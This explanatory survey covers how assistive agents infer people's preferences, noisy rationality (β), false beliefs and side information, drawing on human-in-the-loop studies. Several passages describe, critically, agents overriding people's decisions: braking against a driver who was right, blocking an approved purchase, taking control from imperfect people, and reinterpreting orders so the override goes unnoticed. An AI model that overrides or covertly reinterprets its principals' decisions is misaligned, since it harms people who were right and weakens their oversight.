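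β can also vary within one person. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four teachers who each had a speciality. A teacher's β was highest for questions about that speciality and fell off with distance from it. The teachers compared pairs of short clips to train a program to balance a pole on a cart or make a simulated figure walk. The table shows the average score over five runs and how much the runs varied (one standard deviation).

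| Who answers, and which clips they compare | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, clips the program is unsure about | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Teacher with the highest β, clips the program is unsure about | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Teacher with the highest β, similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Teacher with the highest β, a mix of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

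Similar clips usually belong to the same speciality, so at least one teacher can judge them well. When a question compares clips from two specialities, every teacher has a low β. Asking about similar clips didn't help with pole balancing, perhaps because many of those questions yielded little information.

These scores show how much an agent could gain from knowing who is good at what. In the experiment, Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the program this information, as each teacher's β for every question. They say that this isn't possible with real people, and that their first attempts to estimate β suggest it will be hard.

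Ignoring such differences can lead an agent to rank a person's options in the wrong order. In an example by Xing, options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. The person finds it hard to compare A with B or C, but easy to see that B is better than C. Suppose she compares each pair 100 times, and prefers A to B 60 times, A to C 60 times and B to C 88 times. She chooses the better option most of the time in every pair, but B wins 128 times in total and A only 120, so a model with a single β ranks B first.

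Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on which of two language models gave the better answer. No single set of scores could explain the votes, even allowing for chance (p = 0.008), but the best set came very close. The mismatch could also have arisen because the votes came from many people asking about different things.

A person may also pay attention to only some features of the options she is comparing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) therefore gives each feature a separate β in each question. If the homeowner compares two heating schedules by temperature without looking at the price, the β for price is 0. The agent then learns which temperatures she likes without concluding that she doesn't care about money.

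### Mistakes that are not noise

β can represent low consistency but not consistent error. Suppose the homeowner compares ten pairs of heating plans whose values the agent knows, with a gap of 1 in each pair. She always chooses the plan with the lower bill this month, but that plan is better over the whole year in only five of the pairs. She is right half the time, so her estimated β is ln 1, or 0.

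An agent that relied on this estimate would treat all her choices as coin flips. But the rule "she looks only at this month's bill" predicts all ten of them. If the agent knew that, it could rely on her completely for the first kind of choice and help her with the second. (Choices can also look random because she knows something relevant that the agent doesn't.)

Modeling a bias as noise can still be useful. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who neglected the future, people who paid too much attention to the most intense moments, and people who overestimated or underestimated the chances of a good outcome. A robot learning from the first two groups' demonstrations generally did better with a fitted β than with an assumed β of 1. For people who had both of these biases, regret was 0.37 with a β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the robot knew the exact biases.

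A fitted β did not help with the optimists and pessimists, who had false beliefs about what would happen. The best β for them varied a lot from one goal to the next, so a β estimated from practice tasks was of little use for a new goal. When the bias was strong, no combination of goal and β came close to reproducing their behaviour. When short-sightedness was extreme, the model fitted the behaviour well and β was stable, but nearly every goal explained the choices equally well, so the robot couldn't tell which one was right.

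Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, suggest lowering β for individual choices that are probably due to a cognitive bias. In the example they use, people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. In their method, a language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the person's choice. The new β is

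β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With a θ of 0.5 and a k of 10, for example, β is 0.98 when D is 10% and 0.02 when D is 90%. D depends on the answer the person chose, so someone who avoids the trap in the Linda question keeps a high β.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions covering 29 biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They used the labels to train a small language model, which gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after training with the adjusted β and about 1.8% after training with a fixed β. No fixed, positive β could have solved the problem, because under the noisily rational model any positive β means that people choose the better option more often than not.

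The method works only for biases that the judging model can detect. It gained more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β on every bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, and at most 1 point on the four where the judge's accuracy was close to chance. The labels were artificial, and Horter and colleagues chose k and θ using questions with known answers, so the experiments don't show that the judge can find biases in real people's choices without an answer key.

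Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since a language model decides which of a person's stated preferences to discount. They think discounting is justified for biases that psychologists have long studied. But many questions about preferences, unlike the Linda question, have no provably correct answer. If an agent used this method to weigh objections to its own plans, its judge might label an unusual wish as a bias. The person's β would then drop because of what she asked for, even if she had always chosen consistently before.

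## Inferring what a person believes about how the world works

Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop on ice, but its driver believes it needs 20. At every icy junction, he brakes 20 metres before the stop line and slides 20 metres past it. He loses one point for every 10 metres between the line and where the car stops.

| Where he brakes | Where the car really stops | Where he expects it to stop |
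|---|---|---|
| 10 m before the line | 30 m past | 10 m past |
| 20 m before | 20 m past | at the line |
| 30 m before | 10 m past | 10 m short |
| 40 m before | at the line | 20 m short |
| 50 m before | 10 m short | 30 m short |

An agent that knows he wants to stop at the line and explains his driving with the noisily rational choice model would conclude that he is erratic. He loses 2 points each time, while someone who picked one of the five braking points at random would lose only 1.4 on average. His estimated β would be 0, the lowest value the model normally allows. An agent that doesn't know his goal and assumes he understands his brakes would make a different mistake, concluding that he likes to stop 20 metres past the line.

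If the agent allows for false beliefs, it can explain his driving by inferring that he wants to stop at the line but wrongly thinks the car needs 20 metres. This gives the agent a third choice besides obeying and overriding. It can brake at 40 metres, which achieves what he wants through an action he would not have chosen. Similarly, if the homeowner turns her dial to 30 only because she wants to reach 20 degrees faster, the agent can heat the room as fast as the system allows and stop at 20.

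### Working backwards from actions to beliefs

The agent has to estimate the person's internal dynamics model, which is what they expect each action to do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) introduced a method that starts with tasks whose goals the agent knows. The method searches for beliefs under which the person's choices make sense. It ignores what happened after each action, since that shows how the world works and not what the person expected.

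The method uses the noisily rational model with β fixed at 1. The value of taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a), includes everything the person expects to gain later as well as now. The soft Bellman equation defines it:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

V(s) = log Σₖ e^Q(s, k)

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, averaged over the situations the person thinks might follow. R is the reward, which the agent knows for the training tasks. γ makes later rewards count for less. V is the value of being in a situation for someone who will keep choosing in the same noisy way. It is called soft because it is a smoothed version of the value of the best action. T is the internal dynamics model, the probability the person gives to each situation s′ that might follow the action. Reddy and colleagues use the known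 reward to solve for T, whereas most earlier methods used the real probabilities for T and solved for the reward.

The driver's actions can reveal what he believes. Suppose he can brake 40 metres before the line or wait until 20, and he waits on all five occasions. If he believed the car needed 40 metres, waiting would look 2 points worse to him, so he would wait only 12% of the time, and the probability of doing so five times in a row would be about 1 in 40,000. If he believed it needed 20 metres, waiting would look 2 points better, and the probability would be 53%. The second belief explains his choices far better. However, a belief that the car needs only 10 metres would explain them equally well, because waiting would still look 2 points better. To rule that out, the agent would have to see him choose between other braking points, such as 20 and 10 metres.

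When each action affects many later ones, the agent has to estimate the values and the beliefs together:

1. Record the person's actions on several tasks with known rewards.
2. Start with a guess at Q for each task and a single guess at T for all of them, since the person's beliefs about the controls should not depend on the goal.
3. Measure how improbable the recorded actions are under Q, and how far Q and T are from satisfying the soft Bellman equation.
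4. Adjust Q and T to reduce the sum of these two penalties, and repeat.

The second penalty connects the actions to the beliefs. Without it, the method could choose any values of Q that fit the actions, and we could learn nothing from them about what the person expects. When situations involve continuous quantities such as speed, the method can't check the equation in every one, so it checks a random sample and assumes the person expects a single outcome from each action.

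### From the intended result to a real action

Once the agent has estimated T, it can work out which situation the person expects next, then take the action whose real outcome comes closest. It can do this without knowing the person's final goal. For example, if someone presses "left" believing that it moves them down, the agent moves them down.

Translating one action at a time would not help the driver, though. At 40 metres he expects the car to keep rolling, so the agent would let it roll. When he brakes at 20 metres, the agent cannot slow the car on ice as quickly as he expects. The agent needs to use his beliefs to infer his goal, then make its own braking plan.

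Reddy and colleagues tested this kind of inference on simulated people who had mixed up the four keys that moved them around a grid. A standard method for learning people's goals, which assumed they knew what the keys did, failed. When the researchers gave the same method the estimated beliefs about the keys, it learned the goals accurately.

### Why one training task is not enough

The grid had 49 squares, any of which could be the target. If the agent has only seen someone head for one target, it can explain every key press by supposing that the person thought the key would take them straight there. A second target makes this explanation much harder to sustain, because the same key can't lead from the same square straight to two different places. In the simulations, the estimated beliefs became more accurate with more training targets.

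Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs the method could infer. The restricted version could infer that a person thinks "left" does what "down" does, but not that they think it makes them jump across the grid. A full table of beliefs for the grid has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries, while the restricted one has 49 × 4 × 4 = 784. The restriction helped when the simulated person confused the keys in the same way everywhere, but the results were mixed when the confusion differed from square to square.

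The restriction would be harmful in the driver's case. He expects the brakes to slow the car faster than they can on ice, but the restricted method can only represent outcomes that some real action produces. It could therefore never infer his belief, however many junctions the data covered.

In another simulation, the person steered a moving point towards a target. The keys changed the point's speed, but the person thought they changed its position directly and that the point would stop as soon as the person let go. Reddy and colleagues based this false belief on an older psychological finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. With 49 training targets, the method recovered the belief, and translating the person's actions moved the point almost straight to the target instead of back and forth around it.

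These simulations gave the method a lot of data, with 1,000 demonstrations for each target. The simulated people also chose nearly optimally given their beliefs, as the method assumes, but real people might not.

### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave the method nine tasks with known goals. Each participant played 45 rounds alone and 45 with the agent translating their actions. The order varied so practice would not favour either condition.

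Without help, people crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. According to the method, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, where the forces are weaker. With the agent's help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Reddy and colleagues plot these rates but don't give the numbers. Players also switched between actions faster, making 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the lander stable. The lander's average speed fell by 30%.

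Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |

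The change in the second row could be due to chance. When they played alone, players already felt that the game carried out their actions, but not that it did what they meant. The help was far from perfect, since on average people still disagreed that they hadn't crashed (last row).

Reddy and colleagues had no way to check the estimated beliefs directly, but they argue that the improvement gives them confidence in the estimates. This is reasonable evidence, but there are other explanations. The agent made the lander move more slowly, and a slower lander may be easier to fly whatever the player believes about gravity. The study did not compare the method with simply damping the controls. Someone who understands the physics but reacts too late might also look like someone who believes the game is slower than it is. Reddy (2022) suggests in his thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces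 through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding.

The study also provides little evidence about whether the method can tell one person's beliefs from another's, because the participants apparently shared a mistake about this game. For each new player, the agent used beliefs estimated from the previous players' rounds. Reddy and colleagues then estimated the new player's beliefs from that player's unassisted rounds and confirmed that the two estimates were the same.

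Several assumptions limit where an agent could use the method. It needs tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues say it could in principle work without them, but that learning the right beliefs usually becomes too difficult. The method also treats the person's beliefs as fixed and requires the agent to know the real dynamics. Finally, the beliefs have to be simple. The researchers count at most seven parameters for those on continuous tasks, although their formula for the moving point has eight.

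An agent can also correct what the person sees instead of changing their actions. The thesis describes a later system that models how people misjudge the current situation and changes the display to compensate. In Lunar Lander, the system exaggerated the lander's tilt on an indicator by an amount that depended on the player, and players kept the lander more level. In a racing game with a delayed picture, it showed a prediction of the current view. Correcting the display seems preferable when there is time, because the person still decides what to do.

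### Separating beliefs from goals

In 2013, Golub and colleagues had already proposed a method for estimating the internal models that people or animals have of devices they control with brain activity. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) studied two monkeys that moved a cursor this way. A computer used a fixed formula to convert activity in the motor cortex into cursor movements. The monkeys hit nearly every target, but their aim was often slightly off.

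Golub and colleagues looked for a formula, different from the real one, under which the same brain activity would have pointed more directly at the targets. They concluded that the mismatch between this internal formula and the real one explained about 65% of the errors, which might otherwise have been attributed to random noise in the brain. They tested the formula on attempts they had not used to fit it, so the improvement wasn't just a result of overfitting. The experiment was unusually favourable because the researchers had chosen both the targets and the real formula.

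Beliefs about facts matter too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who walks to a vegetarian café by a long route, although a shorter one leads past a donut shop. She may be avoiding temptation. But if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. The paper's model gives a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases that could explain her route. The route suggests that she likes noodles only if she thought the noodle shop was open. An agent that wants to help her needs to know why she took the long route, because telling her about the closure would help if she wanted noodles, while recommending the shorter route would do harm if she was avoiding the donut shop.

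A simpler approach is to choose the person's misconception from a list of possible ones. Reddy and colleagues describe how Rafferty and colleagues (2015) inferred students' misconceptions from their actions in settings such as educational games, then gave personalised hints. This only works if the list includes the student's misconception.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) addresses the full problem, which has three unknowns: what the person wants, what they believe their actions do, and what those actions really do. Because the person's choices depend on their goals and beliefs while the results depend on the real world, the method looks for the combination of all three that makes both the choices and the results most probable. It can learn about things it has never observed. For example, if an expert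 never takes the shortest road, it can infer that the road may be impassable.

However, Reddy and colleagues point out that the algorithm and experiments from Herman's team required the person's beliefs to match reality. When Reddy's team estimated goals and false beliefs at the same time for the people with mixed-up keys, the method did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from known goals. They relate this to a proof that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their biases.

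*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also estimates an expert's goals and beliefs together, but adds a prior for how accurate those beliefs are. The learned behaviour was more robust with a prior that the expert understood the world very well. The tests used simulated robots, but the result is a reason not to explain every surprising action by a false belief.

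Newer systems can work with beliefs expressed in ordinary language. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether an action is likely given a person's goal and belief, so nobody has to write equations for the person's idea of physics. It instructs the model to treat actions that don't fit the belief as very unlikely, except when the person is trying to hinder others. This leaves little room for carelessness, so if the driver braked late once because he was distracted, an agent that reasoned this way might conclude that he misunderstood his brakes.

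### People who learn during the interaction

After sliding past a few lines, the driver will probably start braking earlier. An agent that still assumes he expects to stop within 20 metres would then misinterpret his actions. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates how beliefs change as well as what they are. A neural network takes the person's recent situations, actions and results, and predicts their next belief. The researchers train it on recordings of people learning a task, choosing the network whose predicted beliefs best explain the actions.

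A robot can use these predictions to teach. In a user study, people moved a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, but the arm kept drifting in one direction. The robot could either leave them to learn on their own or mix its commands equally with theirs. When it taught, it first exaggerated the drift so people would notice it sooner, then let them correct for it.

Twelve people provided the training data, and ten others took part in the comparison. Their commands were closer to the best ones when the robot taught them (p = 0.001). But they didn't feel that they performed better or understood the arm better, perhaps because they spent only a few minutes with it. The participants were few and all had technical backgrounds, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for other people. The method also used one average model of learning for everyone.

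People can be learning what they want as well as how to get it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of films before discovering that they like thrillers most. If this person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, the agent can do almost as well by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. But the paper proves that if the agent can assume only that regret shrinks in this way, no method can be sure of learning how much the person likes each kind of film. Someone who settles on thrillers may never show whether they like comedies almost as much or hate them. The agent can recover the relative values if the person is noisily rational, their estimates of their own preferences converge on the truth, and the agent knows their β.

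A person may misunderstand the agent itself. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) considers operators who have a wrong or incomplete idea of how a robot will act, and lets the robot adjust its help as it observes them. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tries to prevent the misunderstanding. Suppose a robot arm is helping someone reach for a tissue with a cup in the same direction. The person can't tell which one the robot is aiming for, so they keep steering in case it is wrong. The proposed robot chooses movements that show which object it is aiming for as well as bringing the hand closer, so the person can correct a wrong guess earlier.

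### When the person was right

Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct, so if the person's actions imply a different model, it treats the difference as the person's mistake. Suppose the driver has fitted winter tyres and the car now stops in 20 metres. He correctly brakes 20 metres before the line, but the agent's model still puts the stopping distance at 40 metres. Because his actions are the same as before, the agent again infers that he wrongly believes the car can stop in 20 metres. It therefore brakes 40 metres before the line, and the car stops 20 metres short, perhaps on a railway crossing.

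When an agent reinterprets an order instead of openly refusing it, it appears to be cooperating, so the person may take longer to realise that it has overridden them. The agent may also fail to notice when its reinterpretation is wrong. In the tyre example, it could measure how far the car travelled after braking and correct its own model. But suppose it thinks an analyst is wrong about how fraud works, and blocks a purchase she approved because it believes this serves her goal of stopping fraud. Blocking the purchase doesn't show the agent whether it was fraudulent, so the agent can keep making the same mistake.

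The agent may also infer a false belief only because it is mistaken about the person's goal. Perhaps the driver knows that the car needs 40 metres and wants to stop outside his house, 20 metres past the line. Or he may plan short-sightedly and dislike braking early, even though he knows the consequences. Tian and colleagues warn that their method would explain such a bias by adjusting its estimate of the person's beliefs, which could lead the robot to influence the person in unintended ways.

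A robot that teaches could make things worse by trying to replace a true belief with a false one. In some of Tian and colleagues' simulations, the robot nudges a person towards a different tray or a different way of picking up a cup. These simulations assume that the robot is right. If its sensors were wrong about which tray had room, the same method would steer the person away from the right tray.

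Once the agent has attributed a false belief to someone, that person's objections may no longer change its conclusion. The driver would say "20 metres is enough" whether he was mistaken or had new tyres, and by Bayes' rule, a statement that is equally likely in both cases is not evidence for either. To persuade the agent, he has to offer something that a mistaken driver probably couldn't, such as a receipt for the tyres. Even then, the agent may reject the evidence, as Gemini at first rejected Karpathy's.

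## Telling a person's mistake from a gap in the agent's own knowledge

The driver with winter tyres was right because he had side information, meaning facts that the person can observe and the agent cannot. When an agent can't explain a person's objection, the person may be confused or may have side information, and the agent's data can look the same in both cases.

Suppose an agent and a nurse in a hospital both check whether drug orders are safe, and the agent relies on electronic records. In a fifth of cases, the patient's wristband shows something missing from the record, such as an allergy discovered that morning. The nurse is right in 95% of these cases and 60% of the others. The agent is right 75% of the time in both groups. It can't see wristbands, so it knows only her average accuracy, 67%. By the basic rule, it should override all her objections.

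The table shows what happens over 2,000 orders if the nurse and the agent err independently.

| | Wristband shows more | Wristband adds nothing | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Objections | 110 | 720 | 830 |
| Correct objections | 95 (86%) | 240 (33%) | 335 (40%) |

The agent's estimate is calibrated because Bayes' rule gives each objection a 40% chance of being correct, and 40% of them are. But among the objections based on wristbands, the agent overrides 95 correct ones and 15 wrong ones. It makes 500 errors in total but would make 420 if it could tell when the wristband mattered.

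More data of the same kind would not help. A second nurse might never look at wristbands and have the same 67% chance of being right about every patient. If the record contains no information about what the wristband shows, the two nurses' answers look the same to the agent.

The agent can ask the nurse, though. The rule that Pugnana and colleagues use to decide when to ask doesn't help here, because every order looks equally promising, but the agent can wait until the nurse objects and then ask whether the wristband shows anything new. If the nurse reports this correctly, 830 questions reduce the errors to 420. Knowing about the wristband in every case would not reduce them further, because when the agent and the nurse agree, it makes no difference who decides.

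### What combining and deferring lose

Nalisnick and colleagues study such problems by sorting cases into groups. A predictor is calibrated for a set of groups if its probabilities match the frequencies within each group. If there is only one group, the predictor only has to match how common each answer is overall, but with very fine groups it comes close to the best possible predictor.

The analysis assumes that the model and the person are each calibrated for their own groups. The person gives a single answer rather than a probability, drawn at random according to what she believes. If she thinks an order is 70% likely to be unsafe, she says "unsafe" 70% of the time.

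They prove that the best possible combination of the model's probabilities and the person's answer stays calibrated for the model's groups, but generally not for the person's, because the same answer can come from different groups. The nurse says "unsafe" both when she has read about an allergy on a wristband and when she only has a vague worry. The agent gives both objections a 40% chance of being correct, although the real figures are 86% for the wristband and 33% for the worry. Kerrigan and colleagues' formula has the same problem, since a confusion matrix averages over all the person's groups.

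In a simulation, a person and a model each saw a number from 0 to 3 and predicted an outcome that depended on both numbers. The combined probabilities were accurate within the model's groups, but within the person's groups they were off by an average of 9 percentage points when the two numbers often coincided and 14 points when they were unrelated. One remedy is to collect several independent answers from the person about the same case, which would gradually reveal her probabilities. Another is to train the model to be calibrated for her groups as well as its own.

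Despite this loss, side information also helps the formula by reducing the double counting of shared evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by changing how confident a classifier was without changing its choices. When the classifier saw the same photos that 145 people had labelled, the best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combined predictions.

They then tested the diagnosis of skin lesions with four simulated doctors. One saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the classifier saw only the image. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combined predictions with this doctor, but not with the other three, who also used the image. This pattern held in 55 of 56 comparisons when the researchers added random errors or a bias towards one diagnosis.

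A calibrated deferral rule provably makes the fewest errors only if none of its groups mixes cases where the person is the better judge with cases where the agent is. A rule that puts all drug orders in one group does not meet this condition. If the nurse were also better than the agent with small children or with one unusual drug, the rule would need even more groups.

This is why the agent usually needs a more precise rule when the person has more expertise. A nurse who had a 95% chance of being right about each patient would be an exception, because the agent could always defer to her.

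Side information can keep the agent from identifying the necessary groups, as the wristbands do. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore consider combining answers more natural than deferring when the person has a lot of side information. Combining wouldn't help with the nurse, though, because an agent using Bayes' rule would also override her every time. To avoid this, the agent needs to know her reason as well as her verdict.

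### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

Someone can eventually check whether a drug order was safe, but there may be nothing to check when a person objects because she wants something different. The agent then has to work out from her behaviour both what she wants and how she errs.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent can't tell a person's mistake from a gap in its own knowledge without further assumptions. They explain behaviour by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed actions. The proof assumes that the agent already knows what the person would do in every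 situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is a game of poker. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money and is relying on the odds. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She wants exactly opposite things in these two explanations, but acts the same way in both. In practice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we would still be relying on many assumptions about how people behave.

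A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way whatever she wanted.
- At every moment, she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
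- At every moment, she wants to do anything except what she does, and she always fails.

Any complete explanation must contain enough information to work out the person's behaviour. These three explanations need only that behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so no complete explanation can be much shorter. Simplicity is also no help in telling the true explanation from its reverse, which differs by only two minus signs. In the reverse, the person wants the opposite of what she really wants, and is as bad at getting it as she really is good at getting what she wants.

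A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment, people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is longer but do not prove it. Their measure of length also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short.

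We assume that people are roughly competent at getting what they want, so when someone shouts "stop", we rule out the possibility that they want the agent to continue and are bad at saying so. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a normative assumption. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and conclude that people must share some of these assumptions. An agent needs them too, and it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

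They also point out that an agent trying to help an imperfect person get what she wants would gain by taking control away from her. If she only seemed irrational because she was acting on information the agent lacked, it would be taking control from someone who was right.

### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

The agent could learn how a person errs from practice tasks with known goals, like those used earlier to estimate β, and assume that she errs in the same way when she pursues her own goals.

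Another option is to assume that people make a particular kind of error, but the assumption may be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes too late. She probably underestimated the work. An agent that blamed her behaviour on a weakness for immediate pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

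A person's errors can be useful evidence of what they want if the agent makes the right assumption about how they err. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their choice doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their choice reveals their preference.

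Shah and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn people's errors from data instead. They simulated people moving around small grids in which some squares added points and others took them away. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or had trouble resisting temptation. They simulated six types in all, each with and without random noise.

A neural network learned to imitate how a person plans by predicting their actions from what they want. The agent can also use the network to search for the wants that best explain the actions it has seen. This assumes that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The table shows the reward an agent would get by acting on the wants it inferred, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

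| How the agent models the person's planning | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisily rational choice | 79.7% |
| Learns it from 7,000 tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Knows no goals, starts from perfect planning and adjusts | 86.4% |
| Knows no goals and has no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The two successful versions of learning each add an assumption, either that some goals are known or that people plan fairly well.

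Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the network can only plan approximately. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while their two learning methods earned about 86% to 87%. They conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. That seems too pessimistic when the agent doesn't know what kind of person it is dealing with. Across all twelve simulated people, the exact calculation averaged only 71.9%, because it earned less than 9% with two of the noisy ones. However, the learning methods used 8,000 demonstrations in simple grids, all from simulated people.

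### When β measures the agent's ignorance

So far, β has described how consistently a person chooses what she wants. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behavior, and updates it as she moves.

The robot is a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. It expects her to head straight for a known destination. A detour looks like a mistake, so the drone lowers its estimate of β. Suppose the drone considers only two values of β, 10 and 0.05, equally likely at first, and she has two possible steps, one worse than the other by half a point. She would take the worse step 0.7% of the time if β were 10, and 49% of the time if it were 0.05. If she takes it, the probability that β is 10 drops from 50% to about 1%. The real system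 compares around ten values and gradually gives less weight to old observations, so its confidence can recover.

A low β spreads out the drone's predictions of where she will go next. The drone plans its route to keep the estimated collision risk below 1%, so it then gives her more room.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone's flight around them. When the walkers had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with β fixed at 10 or 0.05 came closer to the walkers and took longer to arrive. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

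When someone behaves unexpectedly, giving her more room is sensible whether she is confused or avoiding a spill, so the drone doesn't need to know why. The cause matters much more if the drone has to decide whether to follow her instructions.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to a robot arm that carries cups. The robot can represent three things a person might care about: moving smoothly and efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. It estimates β together with the importance of each.

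When a simulated person perfectly demonstrated how to keep the cup close to the table, the robot identified the goal and estimated a high β, its measure of the person's rationality. A real person's less precise demonstration led it to the same goal with a somewhat lower β. Then a simulated person perfectly demonstrated how to keep the cup away from her own body, a goal the robot could not represent. The robot considered all the goals it could represent about equally likely and estimated the lowest β of the three, even though she had made no mistakes.

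The robot also estimates β from pushes on its arm. It compares the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features it can represent, and takes β to be inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces. For instance, suppose a force of 3 would have been enough to lower the cup as far as it went. If the person pushed with a force of 3.2, the squares differ by 1.24. If she pushed with a force of 5, mostly sideways, they differ by 16, and β is about 13 times lower. The robot takes the low β as a sign that she cares about something it can't represent, and so learns less from the push.

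In one example, a person pushed a robot's arm to keep a cup of coffee upright, but the robot's model of her preferences included only the distance to the table. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly inferred that she cared about this distance, and its movements became jerky. When it estimated β instead, it mostly ignored her pushes and moved smoothly. It avoided the wrong inference but still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

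When β is low, Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person on a shared task can stop and ask what she means. If the robot is doing its own task near her, they say it may be appropriate to dismiss the correction and continue. In the coffee example, the estimate of β is the same in both cases, but asking could prevent a spill, while dismissing the correction would mean overriding someone who was right.

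An agent therefore shouldn't use a β estimated this way as a measure of the person's reliability, because β is low both when she makes many mistakes and when she has a good reason that is missing from the agent's model. Repeated observations can help distinguish the two. One person's detour could be a mistake, but if sixteen people walk around the same spot, they are probably avoiding something on the floor.

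The opposite error is also possible. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may find a goal in its model that explains a correction fairly well, and dismiss the remaining mismatch as slight noise. This is more likely with a richer model, which can explain almost any single correction. The robot may then need many varied corrections to detect that no goal in its model explains them all.

### Testing whether experts know more than the data

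If correct answers are available, an agent can test whether people have useful side information without knowing what it is. The method comes from Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*:

1. Find pairs of cases that look identical, or nearly identical, in the data.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two answers.
3. Count the errors after these swaps, and repeat the whole process many times.
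4. Compare the results with the expert's real number of errors.

If the expert relies only on the data, any difference between her answers to two identical cases is random, so swapping the answers should help as often as it hurts. If swapping nearly always makes her answers worse, she must have been distinguishing the cases by information the data doesn't contain.

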